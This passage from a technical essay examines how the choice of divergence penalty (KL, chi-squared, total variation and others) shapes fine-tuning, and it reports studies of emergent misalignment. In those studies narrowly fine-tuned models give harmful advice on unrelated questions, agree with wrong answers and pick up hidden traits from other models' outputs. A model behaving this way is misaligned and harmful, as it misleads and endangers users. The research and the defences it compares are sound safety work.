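A predictor of lost benchmark scores might also predict lost safety. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on school mathematics, and their safety and helpfulness scores both fell as KL grew. Joshi and colleagues included jailbreak resistance and refusal of harmful requests among their nine old abilities. As they varied the training settings, most of the nine rose and fell together, so three benchmarks were enough to choose the same settings as all nine.

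Average damage doesn't show which abilities were damaged most. When Padmanabhan and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on synthetic news, it lost 25 points in mathematics and 15 in instruction following, but only about 1 on a broad set of reasoning problems. Across four models, the abilities that had improved most during post-training (the stage after a model learns to predict text) tended to decline most, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.98. Developers usually add safety behaviour during post-training too.

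Some damage shows up mainly as new behaviour rather than ordinary forgetting. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with hidden security flaws, and the models began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting self-harm in reply to everyday requests for advice. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, produced the same effect with bad legal advice. Misaligned answers to general questions rose from 0.08% to 25.3%. If nothing else had changed, the reverse KL would be 1.24, while the forward KL, which best predicted forgetting in the toy model, would be only 0.29.

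### Penalties against emergent misalignment

In the LessWrong study *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways to stop the effects of narrow training from spreading. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of good behaviour to try to confine the harm to medical questions. Simply adding these examples to the training data slightly reduced alignment on other questions. DPO and a KL penalty on the same examples gave the two best trade-offs.

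In a second test, a small Gemma model learned to find greatest common divisors from conversations in which the user's proposed answer was always right. It also learned to agree with wrong answers. A KL penalty and a penalty on changes in activations both helped, but removing the part of each update that affected the good examples worked best. The results varied widely between runs. Only examples about common divisors prevented the model from agreeing with wrong answers on that topic.

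Kaczér and colleagues tested safeguards on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with four harmful datasets covering code, law, medicine and security. They wanted a safeguard to stop harmful behaviour from spreading while still letting the model learn the narrow behaviour in the data, which stood in for whatever a customer might want to teach it. The table shows their results averaged over the four datasets.

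| Safeguard | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers within the training domain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty on the training data | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Penalty on activation distance | 18.8% | 36.0% |
| "Evil" vector added during training | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| 5% extra data: original model's answers | 1.9% | 36.6% |
| 5% extra data: selected safe answers | 1.0% | 36.3% |

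The KL penalty stopped most of the spread but also blocked much of the intended learning. In another test, the model had to learn arithmetic with the meanings of the operators swapped. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while the KL penalty kept it at 0% or 1%. The penalty did not impair learning when the model was trained to answer questions in Faroese.

The activation penalty had almost no effect on either column at any of five strengths. It was probably too weak to constrain training at all, so this result is weak evidence about activation distance in general. The vector instead pushes activations towards a harmful persona during training, so that the weights do not have to move in that direction.

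Training on the original model's answers to ordinary harmless requests acts as a forward KL penalty, much like InstructGPT's reward for its old training text. It prevented nearly as much spread as the explicit penalty without impeding the narrow task, so the choice of prompts may matter more here than the choice of formula. A LessWrong reader made a similar point about Azarbal and colleagues' study, asking why a KL penalty should differ so much from adding data if the original model had written the answers. However, each of Kaczér and colleagues' figures comes from a single run, and the best penalty strength varied by task. A weaker KL penalty solved the problem for code with almost no loss of learning, but left most of it in place for legal advice.

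Penalties on activations can also be more selective than a distance. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) identifies internal features that cause emergent misalignment and penalises only their movement in the harmful direction. Misalignment can still return with prolonged training. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) studies models that pick up a hidden trait from another model's outputs, and penalises drift along a single direction linked to that trait. With this penalty, 6.5% of responses were malicious, compared with 3.6% to 26.3% under KL penalties of different strengths.

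A smaller distance between the original and trained weights may mean more unintended damage. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that becoming broadly misaligned takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming misaligned in one domain. A developer who looked for the smallest change in weights that fitted the harmful data would therefore tend to get the broadly misaligned model. Soligo and colleagues also found that a KL penalty suppresses broad misalignment only while it is applied, and that the misalignment generalises after a little further training without it.

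## Whether any distance is neutral between values

Experiments on forgetting and misalignment do not settle which distance a developer should use, so a developer might look for one that favours nobody's idea of a good model. One could reasonably call some distances neutral in this sense, because in certain cases they all lead to the same edit.

### Small changes

The two KLs nearly agree when a model barely changes, and so does every other smooth f-divergence, up to a constant factor. If every ratio new/ref is close to 1, then

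D_f(new‖ref) ≈ ½ · f″(1) · Σ (new(y) − ref(y))²/ref(y)

The sum is the same for every f, and only the constant f″(1) changes. For the functions that Wu and colleagues list, the constant is 1 for forward and reverse KL, 2 for chi-squared, and 3 for the mixture of chi-squared and reverse KL. Dividing β by this constant cancels the difference. For example, a chi-squared penalty with β = 0.1 and a reverse KL penalty with β = 0.2 lead to almost the same model, if that model stays near the reference model.

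Statisticians call this way of measuring small changes the Fisher metric. Nikolai Čencov proved in 1972 that, apart from a constant factor, it is the only metric of its kind that is unaffected by uninformative detail. Suppose both models end half of their "Yes" answers with a full stop and half with an exclamation mark. Counting these as two answers instead of one adds no information about how the models differ, so the distance should stay the same. But if 0.1 of probability moves from one answer to another, the sum of squared changes is 0.02, and it falls to 0.01 when each answer is split into two equal halves.

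The three divergences stop agreeing when ratios become large. The table shows how much one answer adds to each divergence, per unit of its reference probability. Chi-squared is halved so that all three agree near a ratio of 1. Each f is also adjusted to have a slope of zero at that ratio, which doesn't change the total divergence.

| New/ref | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Chi-squared, halved |
|---|---|---|---|
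| 0.1 | 1.40 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| 1.1 | 0.0047 | 0.0048 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 14.0 | 40.5 |
| 1,000 | 992 | 5,909 | 499,000 |

Safety developers want some common answers to become very rare and fear that some very rare ones will become common, so they mostly work where the columns differ. The agreement is more useful for limiting a single training update, where the ratios are usually near 1. It also doesn't hold for the largest ratio, Wasserstein distance, or TV, whose f has a corner at 1.

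### Requirements about categories

Philosophers similarly ask how to revise someone's probabilities as little as possible while taking new evidence into account. Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, give the example of a theft with four equally likely suspects, two of them left-handed. New evidence makes it 80% likely that the thief is left-handed, but does not otherwise distinguish between the suspects. Each left-handed suspect's probability rises from 25% to 40%, and each of the others' falls to 10%. This follows Jeffrey's rule, which gives each category its new total probability and keeps the proportions within it the same.

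Diaconis and Zabell prove that Jeffrey's rule minimises every f-divergence from the old probabilities. It is the only minimiser if f is strictly convex, but others can tie with it under total variation. So a developer who requires only that refusals make up 10% of answers and harmful answers 1% gets the same model whether they minimise forward KL, reverse KL or chi-squared. This is probably the best practical argument for neutrality, because many safety requirements only set the shares of different kinds of answer.

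The developer still has to judge whether the proportions inside each category are worth keeping. Diaconis and Zabell write of this judgment, "Mathematics has nothing to offer here." Keeping the proportions can also raise the probability of harmful answers that a classifier missed, as conditioning on a ban can.

The agreement also fails when categories overlap. Diaconis and Zabell start from two independent yes-or-no features, each true half the time, and require each to be true two thirds of the time. Suppose the features are that an answer is polite and that it is accurate. The distances then give different models:

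| Distance minimised | Both | Only polite | Only accurate | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | .444 | .222 | .222 | .111 |
| Forward KL | .463 | .203 | .203 | .130 |
| Chi-squared and TV | .417 | .250 | .250 | .083 |

A developer who particularly dislikes answers that are both rude and wrong would choose the last row. Diaconis and Zabell compare only reverse KL and TV, but the difference leads them to urge caution about any claim that one method of revising probabilities is the only correct one.

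### Axioms that lead to KL

Shore and Johnson tried to establish such a claim in 1980. In their setting, someone starts with a prior guess, learns some averages and has to produce new probabilities. Korbel (2026), in *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, sets out their four axioms, which in plain words are:

- The method gives exactly one answer.
- Relabelling the possible outcomes only relabels the answer.
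- Information about one group of outcomes does not affect the relative probabilities within another group.
- Treating two independent systems together gives the same result as treating each one alone.

Shore and Johnson concluded that the method must minimise KL(new‖prior), which is reverse KL if the prior is the reference model.

Imre Csiszár reached reverse KL by a different route in *Why Least Squares and Maximum Entropy?* (1991), and summarised the argument in *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures* (2008). Under his axiom of weak scaling, if the only requirement is on the combined probability of two answers, the two keep their old proportions. Under his axiom of transitivity, a developer who meets a loose requirement first and a stricter one afterwards ends up with the same model as one who goes straight to the stricter one. Given some milder conditions, weak scaling leaves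 only f-divergences and transitivity leaves only Bregman divergences. Reverse KL is the only distance in both families.

Forward KL fails transitivity. In the example above, minimizing it makes 46.3% of answers both polite and accurate if the developer imposes the two requirements at once, but 44.4% if the developer imposes politeness first and then adds accuracy.

Csiszár's approach leads to squared Euclidean distance for any list of numbers, such as an activation, if shifting or rescaling all the lists should make no difference. But one of the axioms treats every entry in a list alike, and the case for this distance is only as good as that assumption. The steering experiments showed that the assumption suits activations badly.

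### Objections to the axioms

Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, argues that the uniqueness proofs are flawed or assume too much. For a uniform prior, Uffink found that a whole family of methods satisfies the reasonable part of the axioms. Each one maximises

(Σ new(y)^q)^(1/(1 − q))

for some positive q. As q approaches 1, this gives the same answer as reverse KL. With q = 2, it ranks new models exactly as chi-squared does.

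The dispute concerns the fourth axiom. In the example, neither requirement mentions a link between politeness and accuracy. Reverse KL keeps the two features independent, so accurate and inaccurate answers are each polite two thirds of the time. Under forward KL, accurate answers are polite more often than inaccurate ones, and under chi-squared less often. Shore and Johnson assumed that if the requirements mention no link, the resulting distribution must not have one. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, reply that not knowing about a link is different from knowing there is none. They show that KL is the unique choice only with an additional axiom, strong system independence.

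The debate continued for years. Korbel recounts that Pressé and collaborators defended Shannon entropy, the q = 1 case, arguing that the alternatives introduce biases the data do not support. Tsallis questioned whether their reading of the axiom suits systems with strong correlations. Somazzi (2025) makes the same objection in *Generalized Maximum Entropy* and advises practitioners on when to use the wider family.

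The extra axiom is reasonable for someone estimating unknown facts about two unrelated systems, but a developer has no such fact to estimate about how often a model ought to be both rude and wrong. Weak scaling similarly makes sense when two outcomes differ only in their prior probabilities, but a developer also knows that one answer is cautious and the other harmful.

Following Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, Csiszár holds that the real justification for a measure is what people can prove with it. By that standard, the ratio cap's limit on expected harm is as good a reason to use it in safety work as the axioms are to use reverse KL.

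### Least squares and unlikely possibilities

Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew proposed another principle for changing beliefs in 2010. They argued that people should minimise the expected inaccuracy of their beliefs, and measured inaccuracy by squared distance from the truth. If the old beliefs supply the expectation, then

expected inaccuracy of new = Σ (new(y) − old(y))² + constant

so the best new beliefs are the closest to the old ones in squared distance. When evidence fixes the totals of some categories, this rule adds the same amount to every possibility within a category, instead of multiplying them by the same factor. It stops at zero if a subtraction would make a probability negative.

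Suppose a developer wants informative answers to rise from 60% to 80%, and one answer in a thousand is informative but dangerous. The results are:

| Answer | Before | Jeffrey's rule | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative, ordinary | .599 | .799 | .699 |
| Informative, dangerous | .001 | .0013 | .101 |
| Refusal | .300 | .150 | .200 |
| Off-topic | .100 | .050 | 0 |

Squared distance makes the dangerous answer 101 times as likely. Benjamin Levinstein argued in 2012 that Leitgeb and Pettigrew's way of updating is irrational, and rejected squared measures of inaccuracy for that reason. A logarithmic measure avoids the problem. Using it is equivalent to minimising KL(old‖new), or forward KL, and leads back to Jeffrey's rule.

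The objection is strong when applied to beliefs, because evidence that an answer is informative gives no reason to multiply the odds of one unlikely possibility. When it is applied to a model's behaviour, its strength depends on what the rare answer is. Some designers would welcome the rise to 10% if the answer were a valuable minority opinion instead of a dangerous instruction.

### Why relabelling matters

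KL divergence in either direction, total variation, chi-squared, the largest probability ratio and the squared distance between probabilities all stay the same if we rename the answers in the same way for both models. Any distance with this property does not depend on which answers are dangerous.

Suppose the reference model gives a harmless synonym and a dangerous answer the same probability. One edit moves some probability from a third answer to the synonym, and another moves the same amount from the third answer to the dangerous one. Let "swap" exchange the names of the synonym and the dangerous answer. Then

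D(synonym edit, ref) = D(swap(synonym edit), swap(ref))
= D(dangerous edit, ref)

The first line holds because renaming makes no difference. The second line holds because the swap turns the first edit into the second and leaves the reference model unchanged, since the two answers are equally likely under that model.

Reverse KL can help when the dangerous answer is rarer than the synonym under the reference model, because it then penalizes promoting the dangerous answer more. But this penalty depends on the reference model's probabilities, which don't reliably track danger. Promoting a harmless but unusual phrase incurs the same penalty as promoting an equally rare dangerous answer, and the penalty is small for dangerous answers that the reference model already gives often.

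A distance can tell the two edits apart only if it depends on which answer each probability belongs to. A Wasserstein distance does this through its ground cost. Csiszár's more general theorem also allows a separate function for each answer, so a developer could use a weighted divergence that gives more weight to changes to dangerous answers. Someone has to set these costs or weights, either directly or by choosing embeddings to generate them.

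### Treating outputs alike and treating people alike

A distance that treats outputs alike may still favour some people's values. Suppose one person mainly fears new kinds of harmful answer and another mainly fears lost skills. Reverse KL suits the first and forward KL the second, although neither distance depends on how the answers are labelled. An average of the two would suit someone who worries about both equally.

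If two people disagree about which of two edits is the smaller change, no distance can match both judgments. Any distance either makes one edit smaller, which only one of them accepts, or makes the edits equal, which both reject.

Treating a synonym and a dangerous answer as equal is itself a judgment about what matters, and one that almost nobody accepts.

A distance that ignores the names of outcomes is still fair in a narrower sense. If people dispute which of two political opinions is harmful, and the reference model gives both equally often, the distance makes both equally hard to suppress. A company whose users disagree about politics has good reason to want that. This fairness is lost if the reference model gives one opinion 90% of the time, because the imbalance then affects the result, as in preference collapse.

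### Choices outside the formula

Changing the reference model can matter as much as changing the distance. Suppose a model refused a certain request 2% of the time before safety training and 95% of the time afterwards, and a developer builds a new model that also refuses it 95% of the time. Counting only whether each model refuses that request, the new model's reverse KL is 3.5 from the model before safety training and zero from the one after it. The refusals are therefore a large departure if the reference is the model before safety training, but if it is the model after, they are the default and any later change to them has to be justified.

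A model trained by RLHF inherits its reference model's relative probabilities, and the coefficient β determines how much a given difference in reward can change them. Choosing β therefore means deciding how far to trust the reward over the reference model's probabilities.

People also choose the requirement. Researchers usually require the new distribution's average to equal the average observed in the data. *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* finds the physicist E. T. Jaynes's defence of this practice unsatisfactory and considers several alternatives. In Go and colleagues' work, the requirement can be that half of the people a model mentions are women. Another designer might prefer to match the actual share of women in each profession, and no distance can determine which target is right.

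The choice of prompts also affects the result, because the usual penalty averages the distance over them. If a model has a reverse KL of 10 on one prompt and zero on 999 others, the average is 0.01. If the model reaches that KL of 10 by always giving an answer that used to have a probability of 1 in 22,000, the average TV is only 0.001, while the average chi-squared is about 22. The choice of distance therefore affects how visible a concentrated change is, but averaging can hide the change under any distance if the prompt is rare enough.

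Rare prompts may come from a particular group, such as speakers of a language with few users. If that group sends one prompt in a thousand, a developer who averages over ordinary traffic could report a KL of 0.01 even though every answer the group receives has changed completely. Giving each language equal weight would reveal the change, but each user of a common language would then count for less than each user of a rare one. Developers have to choose whose prompts to count, and how heavily, before they can apply any formula.

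### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science call a related problem inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgments when they accept a hypothesis, because no evidence is conclusive and they have to decide how much is enough. The amount they need depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

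Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to choices made earlier in research. In studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats, pathologists disagreed about some borderline liver samples. Classifying more of them as cancerous risks needless regulation, while classifying fewer risks missing a real danger. Following a fixed procedure does not avoid the choice between these risks, because the procedure sets the balance between them.

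The choice of distance and threshold also sets a balance between two risks. Suppose a company releases an update only if its distance from the tested model is below 0.05. Under reverse KL, an update that raises an answer's probability from one in a million to 1% fails the check, while one that lowers it from 1% to one in a million passes. Forward KL reverses these results. A company using reverse KL would therefore risk releasing a model that has lost a safety behaviour, while a company using forward KL would risk releasing one that has gained a dangerous behaviour.

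Douglas also distinguishes two ways of using values. Scientists may consider the harm that errors would do when they decide how much evidence to demand, but they should not accept a conclusion because they like it. Similarly, a developer may choose reverse KL because new harmful behaviour would be the worse mistake, but should not choose it to make a particular update look small.

Critics of Rudner reply that scientists can leave these decisions to others. Richard Jeffrey, who devised the rule for changing beliefs, argued in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and not accept or reject hypotheses at all. A vaccine might be safe enough for animals but not for children, so no single verdict would suit both uses. Rudner had already answered that scientists who report a probability still accept a claim, that the probability is correct. Gregor Betz later defended a version of Jeffrey's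 approach, in which scientists hedge their statements until nobody could reasonably doubt them. Isaac Levi argued instead that scientists commit themselves to the standards of their field, which can leave no room for personal values.

Jeffrey's reply works fairly well for audits. An auditor can publish the total variation distance and the KL divergence in both directions, and let readers decide how worried to be. The reply does not work for training, because an optimiser needs a single objective and produces a single model. Levi's reply has a different weakness. If all developers agreed to use reverse KL, none could pick a distance to suit a particular update, but the shared standard would still be more lenient towards lost behaviour than towards new behaviour.

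### What developers can do

Publishing several distances takes little work and reveals many disagreements between them. For example, a gap between forward and reverse KL divergence suggests whether a model has mainly gained or lost behaviour. The figures mean little unless the developer also names the reference model and the prompts, and says whether the distance is measured over tokens or whole answers.

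Distances that ignore which answer is which cannot show whether a change was dangerous, even if an auditor publishes ten of them. The auditor has to sort answers into categories and report how each category's total probability changed. Csiszár notes that merging answers into categories never increases an f-divergence, so one computed from the category totals cannot exaggerate the overall distance, though it misses any change within a category.

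A developer can avoid the problem of averages by setting a worst-case limit, which caps the distance on each prompt so that small changes on other prompts cannot offset a large change on one. This limit is hard to test. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts exceeds it, up to 0.3% of all prompts may still do so, at 95% confidence, and attackers do not choose prompts at random.

A uniform cap can also block changes that safety requires. For the dangerous request that the reference model answers harmfully 95% of the time, even conditioning on harmless answers gives a reverse KL of 3.0, so a cap of 1 would forbid it. The developer has to exempt such prompts, and deciding which ones requires the judgment that the cap seemed to avoid.

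A developer can instead publish the penalties for moving probability between broad kinds of answer, which makes the value judgments easy to find and dispute. People with different values can then test whether their disagreement changes the edit. In the household-chemicals example, any penalty above 0.4 for moving probability from direct to harmful answers led to the same edit, so people who would set it at 0.5 and 0.8 would get the same result, but someone who would set it at 0.3 would get a different one.

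A published list of how heavily each change counts can still be a bad one, and the people most affected may have no say in it. For training, though, such a list has a clear advantage over a standard divergence, which also weights every change but gives outsiders no list to challenge.
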